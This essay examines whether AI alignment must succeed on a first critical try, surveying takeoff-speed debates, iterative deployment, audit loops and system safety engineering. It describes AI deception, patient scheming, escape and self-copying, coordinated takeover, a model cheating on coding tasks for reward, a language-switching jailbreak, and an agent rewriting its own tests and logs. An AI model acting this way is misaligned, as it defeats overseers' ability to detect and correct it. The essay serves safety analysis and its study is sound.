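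Part of the dispute was about what to measure. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody had been able to tell from the score at which value a model would become useful. A score can improve by one point a year for twenty years while the model remains a toy, and the next point can make it dangerous. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky should name a measure he did care about, such as revenue or jobs done, and that Christiano would predict gradual change in that too. Gwern's point is more troubling for a safety engineer, because a smooth trend helps only if somebody knows at what point along it models become dangerous.

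Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet and had great trouble finding one. Both expected steady growth, but Yudkowsky expected it only until a sudden end, so their forecasts agreed about nearly everything that anyone could check before then. Yudkowsky would also have little chance to collect his winnings if he was right.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on a bet about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. A gold medal would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, while the lack of one would raise Christiano's relative credibility by only about a tenth. Christiano doubted that the bet tested their central disagreement, since few people had worked on the problem and there was no trend to extrapolate.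 Even so, he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for gold, and a commenter on Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals are weak evidence about progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. That weakens the case for a sudden leap in 2025, but Christiano's forecast was still wrong about how soon the ability would come, and by his own rule the result should have made him more worried about a fast takeoff.

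### What reasons did developers give?

Testing had started to return before any of this. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Christiano and colleagues treated safety as a matter of preventing accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Their running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to cross the room faster, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. They listed five such problems and suggested experiments on each that researchers could run with the AI systems of the time.

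They thought that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation. Takeoff speed was not among their reasons, and their programme would make sense to someone who expected a fast takeoff, expected a slow one, or had never thought about it.

OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model, is harder to classify because the company has explained it in two ways. At first it published only a smaller version, citing concern about people using such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", as quoted by The Decoder. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described this caution as practice for AGI, which the company had once expected to arrive in a single discontinuous moment. In such a world, it wrote, "practicing for the AGI moment is the only thing we can do".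 OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one, an approach it called "iterative deployment".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history, according to Fortune (2025). He said the gradual release of GPT-2 was itself an example of iterative deployment. The reason OpenAI gave in 2019 supports him, because it was concern about misuse, which does not depend on any view of takeoff.

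Between those two dates, OpenAI also treated takeoff speed as something release could influence. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", because it gives people and institutions time to understand the changes and regulate AGI. Many at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and take off slowly, partly because a sudden advance would then have less spare computing power to use. In 2023 the purpose of gradual release was to make the transition gradual, whereas the 2025 statement recommends gradual release because the transition is gradual anyway.

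The 2025 argument also gives too little support for its step from "continuous" to "correctable". MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean and says that OpenAI's plan relies on unproven assumptions. Davidson's three-year takeoff would also be continuous. Developers can learn from the current system only if its failures are survivable and the next system resembles it, and continuous progress doesn't guarantee either condition.

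From 2023, developers added capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and tested models before release to see whether they had reached one. Anthropic introduced the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep precautions in proportion to the harm a model could do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed a few months later and cited the poor state of research on catastrophic risks. The method works only if abilities grow gradually enough for tests to catch them, though neither company based its case on a forecast of slow takeoff. Anthropic's first policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, effective compute grows 10,000-fold over five years, which would mean six or seven rounds of tests about nine months apart. The tests would miss an ability that went from harmless to overwhelming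 between two rounds.

### Catching misalignment and trying again

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman proposes a seven-step strategy that relies on catching and correcting mistakes. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman thinks developers can notice when they have failed to align an AI roughly as capable as a human expert, though he does not expect them to know how to align one.

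1. Start with a model that has learned from a large body of text.
2. Train it further to be helpful, harmless and honest, using the best methods available.
3. Audit it several times along the way by many methods at once, including examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
4. If an audit finds a warning sign, look quickly for the approximate cause.
5. Go back to a point before the fault arose, change the training and try again.
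6. Repeat until the audits find no more warning signs. If the model keeps failing in the same way, change plans and explain why alignment looks so difficult.
7. Release the model gradually, inside the company and outside, and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends developers back to step 4.

This is the test, analyse and fix loop of reliability engineering, applied to the training process instead of a machine. Bowman acknowledges that this approach gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. He expects developers' understanding to be closer to the understanding found in today's machine learning than in today's aerospace engineering.

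Bowman argues that developers must rely on trial and error because they won't have a full theory of alignment in time. They might be only a couple of years from AI that can do much of AI research, the theory could take many years, and competition makes a long wait unlikely. Yudkowsky had used the prospect of rapid progress to argue instead that people must have the theory first. Bowman is writing about a stage at which AI is about as capable as human experts, and his argument requires that stage to last long enough for several rounds of trial and error.

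The strategy also requires that some known technique can reveal a dangerously misaligned model before it does unrecoverable harm. Existing training methods must be able to produce an aligned model, at least in good circumstances. The checks must be varied enough that no model can evade all of them, and Bowman thinks half a dozen, each built to a high standard, would be enough. He wants researchers to test the checks by deliberately building misaligned models that try to evade them.

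He also warns that repeating the loop can wear the checks out, since developers may end up selecting a model that evades them. A simple calculation shows why the number of attempts matters. Let $q$ be the chance that an attempt at training produces a misaligned model, and $m$ the chance that such a model gets past every check. If aligned models always pass, the chance that a model which has passed is misaligned is

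$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{passes})=\frac{qm}{qm+(1-q)}$$

Suppose there are six independent checks and each misses half of all misaligned models, so that $m$, the chance that a misaligned model passes all six, is 1 in 64. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, a model that passes has only a 1.5% chance of being misaligned. If 95% do, the chance is 23%, and developers would need about 15 attempts on average to get a model that passes. A pass after many failures is therefore weak reassurance, even if the checks are as accurate as before. If the checks tend to miss the same models, as Knight and Leveson's programs tended to fail on the same inputs, $m$ could be far higher than 1 in 64.

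Bowman expects both of his main assumptions to start failing once AI is much better at reasoning than human experts. He hopes that earlier, aligned systems will have done enough safety research by then. His strategy is meant to get people safely to that point, but it doesn't settle whether they would still have only one chance to make AI safe after that.

### Learning or selling?

Gradual release also earns money, which makes it hard to take a company's safety reasons at face value. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander compares Altman's essay to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, so that it profits now and bears the costs later. Altman's essay did say that the balance of benefits and harms could shift "at some point" and that OpenAI would then significantly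 change its plans for continuous deployment, but this is a loose commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's reasons for iterative deployment from its 2025 statement. One of them is to put the benefits of AI into people's hands, which would be a reason to release a product even if nobody learned anything from it.

The reply is that use reveals faults that tests miss, whatever the motive for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways its existing evaluations had not covered. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations, added monitoring and then restored limited access, and it concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence for releasing a system in stages, but because it involved only limited use inside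 the company, it is rather weak evidence that the early stages have to include the public. Millions of outside users will certainly try things that employees don't, so developers do learn more from wider release, but it also exposes more people to whatever goes wrong.

Whether a bad result can stop the next stage is a more useful question than motive. A bad result did lead OpenAI to pause, at least for a while. Bowman describes a less clear case, in which evaluations of partly trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 showed that the model was cheating on programming tasks to get a better score. Anthropic changed the training, which reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it, and released the model because it judged that the benefits outweighed the remaining fault.

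## Does a slow takeoff remove the single try?

A slow takeoff would give engineers more systems to learn from and more time to repair them. But engineers could still reach a point after which a failure would leave nobody to make repairs. The single-shot argument's second premise is that the first overwhelming system determines the outcome, and its third is that engineers can learn too little about that system from weaker ones. Yudkowsky defended both premises in 2022 without relying on a fast takeoff.

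### What has to carry over

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky defines the "first critical try" as the first time an AI operates at a level where misalignment would be unrecoverable. One of his examples is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. The definition applies whether AI reaches that level in a week or after twenty years of steady progress.

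His case for the third premise starts from how developers train AI. They let a system act, score the results and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They can't do this with behaviour that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to score it. Training therefore has to happen where a misaligned AI can do little harm, and the good behaviour has to carry over to conditions where the AI could do a great deal of harm.

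Yudkowsky thinks the first builders of a very powerful AI would have to use it for a huge task that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. He uses destroying all the world's graphics chips as an example of roughly how large the task would be, not as a plan. No developer could let an AI fail at something like that a thousand times to train it, which adds to the gap.

He also expects greater intelligence to open up new options and ways of thinking. A fault may then stay hidden at safe levels of intelligence, or come back after an early patch has suppressed it. His main example is deception. He suggests that if we know nothing about the order in which alignment problems will appear, we might guess that deception comes somewhere in the middle. About half of the problems would then first appear after AIs had begun to deceive people. The estimate depends on that guess. If deception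 came late, researchers would meet most of the other problems before AIs began to deceive them.

Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. According to Yudkowsky, this helps to the extent that they foresee the problems, create them and find solutions that still work on the real ones. He doubts they will do all three well enough.

Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that did its huge task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not asking for proof or perfect alignment. He thinks ordinary science could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that a textbook from a hundred years in the future might let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. To answer him, evidence from weaker systems would only have to show that survival is reasonably likely.

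Christiano replied the same year. He accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but argued that people can learn from experiments and failures before it. AIs may begin to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers several chances to study deception. An AI that hid its abilities would also be working against its training, since developers select for ability.

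Christiano also objected that the AI in Yudkowsky's stories tends to be far cleverer than it needs to be to take over. The first dangerous AI should be only just capable of taking over. If a much cleverer one is the first to cause disaster, people must already have dealt with the less clever ones before it.

Yudkowsky had granted that weaker systems provide information, so the two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. They differed on whether that information would be enough.

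### The bottle of water

A critical try is not necessarily a cause for alarm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who analysed the idea in 2024, gives the example of buying a bottle of water and taking a sip. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker will not learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that people don't usually worry about having only one try.

Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to the real ones. The worry about AI therefore needs two further claims that don't follow from there being only one try: that failure is reasonably likely, and that lower-stakes practice cannot make it unlikely enough.

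He places the first critical try at the point where AIs first gain a decisive strategic advantage. People may not know they have reached it. Success would not end the danger, since developers might go on to build one stronger system after another. One LessWrong commenter compared this to a repeated game that you can lose only once.

If $p_i$ is the chance that system $i$ brings disaster, given that people survived the earlier ones, the chance of surviving $n$ such systems is

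$$P(\text{survive}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of ten systems carries a 5% risk, the chance of surviving them all is about 60%. If the first carries a 5% risk and the risk halves with each later system, the chance is about 90%. Developers who learn from each success, or who use each aligned system to help align the next, could therefore have good odds of surviving many critical tries, but they could not use this method to recover from a failure.

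### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Hanson argued in 2008 that no single project would get far ahead of the rest. If he is right, one AI may never be able to defeat everyone else. This would weaken the second premise but not refute it, because, as Carlsmith shows, AIs could have a decisive advantage in four ways.

| Kind of advantage | Who could take control | What would prevent it | Effect of a gradual takeoff with many developers |
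|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI, without help from other AIs | Keeping the rest of the world strong relative to each AI | Makes it much less likely |
| Coordinated | A group of AIs that can agree to act together | Relying less on AIs to restrain AIs, and denying them ways to coordinate | Leaves it in place, and may increase it |
| Short-term correlated | Many AIs that seize power separately within a short period | Keeping enough reserve to handle many failures at once | Leaves it in place |
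| Long-term correlated | Many AIs that seize power separately over a long period | Noticing and reversing each failure before the next ones come | Makes it less likely, if people do correct failures |

Carlsmith thinks we should try to prevent any AI from ever gaining a unilateral advantage. If power stays widely spread and defences keep improving, an AI that tries to take over alone will fail, and people can learn from the attempt. Gradual progress by many developers helps with both.

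The most obvious defence against one powerful AI is other powerful AIs. A company might need one to stop an AI hacker, and another to supervise an assistant whose work its staff can't follow. Together, those defenders could hold more power than the people who rely on them. If they could also agree to act together, using them to stop any single AI from gaining an advantage over people would have given that advantage to the group. Carlsmith suggests leaving some of the defence to people, to AI tools that do not pursue goals, and to technology that people can inspect and understand. Developers can also deny AIs unmonitored channels for making agreements, though he doubts that this would work against highly superintelligent ones.

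Blocking communication between AIs does not prevent correlated failures. A war or natural disaster could suddenly make it easier for many AIs to grab power, and they might all respond in the same way. One visible rebellion could also prompt others, perhaps because the remaining AIs expected tighter control after people suppressed the first. Copies of one model share the same faults, so a world that runs on a few popular models would be especially vulnerable to such failures.

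Time helps most with the long-term kind. Suppose one AI escapes from its developer and starts copying itself, and people need a month to find all the copies. If such escapes happen every six months, people will usually have dealt with one before the next begins. If they happen every three days, about ten will be in progress at any time. A slow takeoff could keep the number of simultaneous escapes low if people use the time to correct failures and do not become more dependent on AI faster than they get better at containing it.

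If takeoff is gradual and involves many developers, the second premise is therefore much less convincing for a single AI than for AIs as a group. For a group, much depends on whether the AIs fail together, which researchers can partly study in weaker systems.

### Faults that more time does not expose

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that trial and error could fail even without a fast takeoff or a scheming AI. He agrees that people usually succeed by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He thinks we will probably survive if that works for AI, so he wants researchers to concentrate on the ways it could fail.

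One reason a slow takeoff may not remove the single try is that attempts to fix a problem can hide it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their code from reporting errors, and it fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's behaviour and developers train it towards higher ratings, has the same flaw. The ratings rise when the AI behaves better, but also when its faults become harder for the raters to notice. This can happen even in a weak system with no intention to deceive. A slow takeoff might make the problem worse, because developers would have time for more rounds of this training.

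Companies have always had incentives to hide problems, and humanity has survived those problems. Wentworth replies that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century technology. The record is therefore reassuring only as long as humanity can survive the problems that companies hide.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The generator works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world. The design can easily be turned into a bomb, but nobody thought to check, and successful tests of the generator would not have prompted them to.

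Even a warning may not help someone who lacks the knowledge to judge it. Wentworth describes a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the procedure lets the enemy see distant places. The lord can't tell which is right without learning a lot of chemistry or mixing the powder himself.

Some harms also take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory trial would not have revealed its effects on people. People discovered them through decades of widespread use, and a test would have needed a similar length and scale. More time would help, but a five-year takeoff would still be too short.

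Christiano had earlier described a problem that Wentworth considers more fundamental. Trial and error improves whatever people measure, but an AI that gets better at satisfying the measure may get worse at what they wanted. For example, you can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but his vote does not tell you whether you helped him decide if she would be good for the country. Christiano expected people to keep correcting their measures for a while, until the whole system became too complicated for them to follow.

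### Can people test what they cannot see?

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, answered Wentworth's list in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagined a team of AI copies, each about as clever as a very clever person, that thinks in readable text. People control how many copies run, how fast they run and what information they receive. They have trained the AI to be "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it, and to report signs of bad intentions in itself and its copies. The training is imperfect, so people have to find and fix the AI's flaws.

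Harms thought watchful staff could probably notice a jump in ability and stop. The AI would help them search for deception, and independent experts could check its ideas about what corrigibility means after other programs had reworded them to remove any persuasive tricks. He still considered the project reckless and likely to fail. As a rough guess, he gave sudden jumps a 25% chance of ruining it, deception 50% and confusion about the goal 70%. If these are independent, the chance of success is

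$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 11\%$$

He disagreed with Wentworth only about whether anyone could know in advance that it would fail.

Wentworth objected that training directly selects for what an AI produces, not how it thinks. Training might reward an AI for sounding as though it had searched its own mind for schemes, whether or not it had. Today's models already sometimes reach an answer one way and then give a different account of how they got there.

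Harms compared this to doubting that a student understands algebra. The student might be cheating or have memorised a few tricks, but a teacher can set harder questions, watch for hidden devices and ask for an explanation. Each good answer is some evidence of understanding. He then imagined a critic replying that motives differ from skills, because a student who knows the teacher is watching can fake an attitude more easily than an ability.

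Wentworth answered that when people measure a proxy for something they can't observe directly, they usually misunderstand how the two are connected, and would sometimes do better to ignore the measurement. He added that fields with this problem make progress mainly where something else corrects them, such as customers who can recognise a bad product.

The history of the Comet supports a more moderate view. Both of its fatigue tests were indirect. The first misled de Havilland, but investigators could trust the second, in the water tank, because they found the same damage in the wreckage. Indirect tests of an AI's motives could be useful too, but researchers would need some equivalent of the wreckage, such as AIs with known faults, to check whether the tests detect what they should.

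### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares built much of their 2025 book on the divide between the time before AI could kill everyone and the time after. They compare crossing it to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but can't bring back for repairs. Critics asked whether such a sharp divide would exist if AI improved gradually.

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier accepts that AI might take over the world but argues that the conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a radical discontinuity between present systems and dangerous ones. If the two are similar, she says, studying present systems should help, and people would have more than one shot at alignment. She complains that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend the idea of a fast takeoff.

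Harms disagrees in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He compares the situation to an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it, however much engineers have learned from earlier spaceflight. He says that Yudkowsky considers present alignment work insufficient but not irrelevant. People may learn something useful from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they will still have no experience of an AI that could have succeeded.

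Harms is right that gradual progress does not by itself provide a second try, but this answers only part of the objection. The asteroid engineers have one attempt and may still be confident, because rockets and orbits will work the same way they did before. The less the dangerous AI differs from earlier ones, the stronger Collier's reply that the attempt is likely to succeed.

In the comments on his post, Collier withdrew her claim that the book depends on an intelligence explosion but kept the charge of discontinuity. Much of the argument that followed was about Sable, the AI in the book's takeover story. Its makers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it forms a plan to escape. Collier took this to mean that Sable had gained new abilities and a new desire in one night. A defender of the book answered that Sable had the same general abilities as before, with more computing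 power and a few plausible technical improvements. The book also says that AIs had been thinking about avoiding retraining since 2024.

Collier replied that if Sable is only a stronger version of existing models, what people learned from those models' failures should help to contain it, and if that knowledge is useless, something has changed abruptly. The defender pointed to past safeguards that broke when conditions changed. For instance, companies trained chatbots to refuse requests for drug recipes in English, and users later found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusals. Similarly, Sable's thinking drifts into concepts its monitors can't read.

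The Portuguese example shows that a safeguard can fail without a large leap in ability, so the dilemma does not always hold. But the example also revealed a general weakness in safety training in a weaker system, and developers could then look for that weakness in other languages and settings. Although this supports the claim that alignment may fail to carry over, it counts against the claim that people could not have found out beforehand.

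Collier also objected to treating the ability to take over as a fixed level of intelligence. Whether an AI can take over depends on the opposition it faces, including other people with AIs of their own. Developing biological weapons or factories might take many slow experiments, however clever the designer. There could be a wide range of capability in which AIs outperform human experts but still can't take control. Carlsmith's remedy for a unilateral advantage relies on the same point. It means that people can strengthen their defences to push back the point at which an AI could take over.

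Harms conceded that the book does not prove superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, because nobody knows how good alignment research will be when superintelligence arrives. Collier said she would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high risk. By then the two were mainly arguing about certainty, which matters for policy because people who think failure is certain have little reason to spend time improving the odds.

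Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also found no clear explanation of why there would be a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that are too powerful to stop. He thought Sable's makers in the story were implausibly careless, because they do no real safety testing even though Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

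### Many shots, or one?

Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, thought people would have many chances to get AI safety right before the consequences became world-ending, though they might waste all of them. He expected a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. If alignment were failing, the accidents should grow larger, and people should see serious ones well before an AI could kill everyone.

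He also doubted that takeover is a single event, and asked whether it would count if an AI took over the United States, North Korea or one company. An AI that already ran a company could do a lot to advance its own goals. To give no warning, it would have to keep pretending so that some later model could take over the world, and hide its intentions perfectly, although current AIs do nothing perfectly.

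Yudkowsky replied that alignment must still carry over from the stage where failures are survivable to the stage where they are lethal, even if the change is gradual. Rob Bensinger of MIRI used a similar argument against the philosopher Will MacAskill. Suppose a government gives a general one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but on some day it becomes large enough for a coup, and the general's loyalty until then does not show what the general will do next.

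Another participant in the discussion with Barak illustrated this with numbers. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try as soon as it believes the chance has reached 23%. Its ability grows smoothly, but its behaviour changes completely on day 23. If its developers could make it overestimate its chances by five points, it would try on day 18, when its real chance was 18%. They would probably survive and learn something. But they could not safely repeat this many times, because five separate attempts with an 18% chance each would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

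That example assumes an AI that waits for the best moment and wants nothing it could get earlier. Barak's objection is strongest against this assumption, because a variety of imperfect AIs with different aims would probably not all wait. The objection is weaker if AIs care about the success of later models, or if the careless ones are caught and the patient ones remain. A commenter described a case in which schemers can avoid detection once they pass a certain level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the less able schemers, which might differ from the dangerous ones in important ways.

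One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming disagreed with him about what failure would look like. The co-author argued that as models get better at recognising tests and receive more safety training, the rate of bad behaviour that researchers observe may fall to zero, and everyone would take this for progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecast AI 2027, expected fairly continuous progress but did not expect an AI to take over its developer's data centre, get caught and be shut down before another one succeeded. He asked Barak which earlier failures would be similar enough to the first unrecoverable one to teach people how to prevent it. Barak answered that many companies would release new models in quick succession, with only modest differences between them. He agreed that it would be risky if one developer had no competition and used its AI only internally.

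MacAskill also pictured a series of small steps, in which people would first align an AI slightly below human level, then use its help to align one at human level, and so on. He asked how anyone could be confident that all this work, including the AIs' contribution, would be insufficient. Bensinger thought that an AI clever enough to contribute the missing ideas would probably be too clever to trust. His analogy of the general does not settle whether people could trust such an AI, because a government could learn about a general's loyalty in ways other than counting the days without a coup. But MacAskill's series helps only if each AI is trustworthy before people rely on it for the next step.

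### What would evidence from weaker systems have to show?

A long record of success is not enough, because people disagree about whether the step into danger resembles the earlier steps. Suppose an alignment method has carried over from one generation of AI to the next $n$ times without a failure. If the next step is of the same kind, a standard rule of thumb (Laplace's rule of succession) puts the chance that the method will carry over again at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Let $r$ be the chance that the step into danger is of the same kind, and $s$ the chance that the method works if it isn't. Then

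$$P(\text{method works}) = r\,\frac{n+1}{n+2} + (1-r)\,s$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $s = 0.2$, ten successes give a 56% chance that the method will work, and a hundred give only 60%. If researchers could raise $r$ to 0.9, ten successes would give about 85%. These numbers are invented, but they show that evidence about how similar the step is can matter far more than a longer record.

Such evidence would have to come from steps that resemble the dangerous one in the ways Yudkowsky worries about. Researchers could choose a method using one generation of models, predict how it will work on the next, and test it there without adjusting it. The later model should have options that the earlier one lacked, such as control of real money or the ability to hide its reasoning. A method that needed a new patch for each generation would fail this test, even if each patch worked.

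Researchers would also need to know whether the AI behaved well because it expected to get caught. They could look for AIs that give up something they want now so that a later model can succeed, since Barak's many warnings depend on AIs not being that patient. They could also give an AI real opportunities to take small things that people could tolerate losing. If the AI behaved honestly in that test, researchers would learn about impatient AIs but much less about patient ones.

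Finally, the tests have to keep up as models become more capable. Researchers can check this by planting known faults in models, as Bowman proposed, and having a separate team look for them with methods that developers have not used in training. If the team keeps finding the faults in more capable models, a fall in bad behaviour is probably real. If it finds fewer of them with each generation, the bad behaviour may only be getting harder to detect, which would be a reason to stop.

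## Can engineering make a system safe before its first use?

Besides testing weaker AIs, engineers can work out in advance how a system could do harm and design it so that it can't. The single-shot argument's fourth premise, that safety engineering works only by learning from failures, rules this out. But military engineers created the discipline of system safety for machines whose first serious accident would have been intolerable.

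### Why "fly-fix-fly" was not enough

Before the 1940s, designers dealt with the obvious dangers and corrected the rest as they appeared. In aviation this became known as "fly-fix-fly", because engineers flew an aircraft until it showed a fault or crashed, repaired the design and flew again. O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety* notes that the approach worked best with aircraft that flew low and slowly. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft in accidents that killed 8,547 people, according to *Safety III* (2020) by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson.

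The Air Force blamed most of these accidents on pilots, but it could not do so with its first long-range ballistic missiles, which had no pilots and often blew up. Contractors built the Atlas missiles and their silos while tests were still going on, because the Air Force wanted them quickly and accepted the cost of later modifications. Each designer looked after the safety of one part, so many problems with how the parts worked together went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during tests within 18 months of entering service. Repairs would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the missile after less than two years, although it had planned to use it for at least ten.

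Fly-fix-fly helps prevent a second accident with the same cause, but the Department of Defense decided that it cost too much and was unacceptable for nuclear weapons. Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety* recounts that the next missile, Minuteman, became the first weapon with a system safety programme written into its contract. In 1966 the department required such programmes in all its development contracts, and MIL-STD-882, the military standard for system safety, dates from the same decade. Contractors had to identify hazards and eliminate or control them early enough to avoid expensive changes later. They also had to use safety data from similar programmes, so the new discipline still relied partly on experience.

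Nuclear weapons are the most impressive example of engineering safety in advance. Bombers carrying them have crashed, for example at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, but no nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, attributes this to simple mechanical devices and three principles. Isolation puts a barrier between the detonators and any source of energy. Incompatibility means that only a very unusual signal opens the barrier, so a short circuit won't. Inoperability means that in a fire or crash some essential part stops working before the barrier does. Luck may have helped too, but engineers developed these protections without an accidental nuclear explosion to learn from.

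### A reliable machine can be unsafe

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a part does what its specification requires. Safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens, but whether the valve is safe depends on what it is connected to and what happens when it opens.

She gives the example of a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The aircraft's software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot followed instructions and every component met its specification, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident.

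Safety and reliability can also conflict. Shutting a system down may be the safest option, but it makes the system less reliable. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but if it does, it may burst at a higher pressure and cause more damage.

The distinction matters for AI because the statistical limits on what testing can show apply mostly to reliability. A developer who cannot show that an AI misbehaves less than once in a billion uses may still be able to prevent that misbehaviour from affecting anything important.

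### How engineers look for accidents that have not happened

Engineers start with hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss in bad conditions. The designers of a chemical plant can't control the wind or who lives nearby, but they can control whether poison gas escapes, so they treat the escape as the hazard.

Designers first try to eliminate each hazard, for instance by replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one. If that isn't practical, they make it less likely, then add ways to contain it, and rely on alarms and escape routes only as a last resort. Some of these measures work without a full list of causes. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink a ship.

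Engineers developed fault trees, an early method of finding causes, for complex programmes such as Minuteman. They put the hazard at the top and work down, asking what could produce it and whether one cause is enough or several must coincide. Suppose a boiler explodes only if its pressure control fails, which has a chance of 1 in 100 in a given year, and its relief valve is also stuck, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000. If the two are independent, then

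$$P(\text{explosion}) = 0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that careless maintenance disables both, the total is about 11 in 100,000. The shared cause that the first tree left out makes an explosion eleven times as likely.

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work forward from each part, listing how it could fail and tracing the consequences. For example, a boiler's relief valve could stick open, which would make the boiler lose pressure and stop working, or stick shut, which could make it burst.

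Both methods suit hardware that wears out, but software doesn't wear out, and its errors are design errors. After the loss of Mars Polar Lander, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory listed specific hazards for the hardware in each phase of the landing. For the software it listed only one, "Flight software fails to execute properly". That is too vague for a programmer to act on, unlike "Software shuts down the descent engines too early".

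System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work, doesn't require anything to fail. It treats an accident as a loss of control and goes through these steps:

1. Name the losses that nobody is willing to accept.
2. Name the hazards that could lead to them.
3. Turn each hazard round into a constraint, a condition that the system must always meet.
4. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
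5. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
6. Work out how each of these unsafe control actions could come about, and add constraints that prevent it.

### Example: an AI that approves its own updates

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain software, including the program that runs the agent. The agent writes updates, tests them and approves them for installation.

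The company wants to avoid two losses: people losing control over which software the agent runs, and serious damage to the company's systems or its customers' data. Two hazards could lead to either loss. The agent might run an update that nobody independent of it has checked, or people might not be able to restore an earlier version in time.

The control structure is a chain in which a safety team sets rules for the agent and can roll it back to an earlier version, and the agent controls the installer, which changes the agent. The team receives test results and logs in return. A diagram of this structure would clearly show two problems. The agent is both a controller and the thing being controlled, and it can rewrite the tests and logs that people would use to judge it.

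| Kind of unsafe action | Agent approves an update | Safety team rolls one back |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld when needed | The agent leaves out an urgent security repair | The team keeps a faulty version running |
| Given when unsafe | The agent approves an update that turns off its logs | The team restores a version with a known security hole |
| Given at the wrong time | The agent approves an update before the tests finish | The team acts after the damage is done |
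| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Installation goes on after an alarm | The team restores some copies of the agent and misses others |

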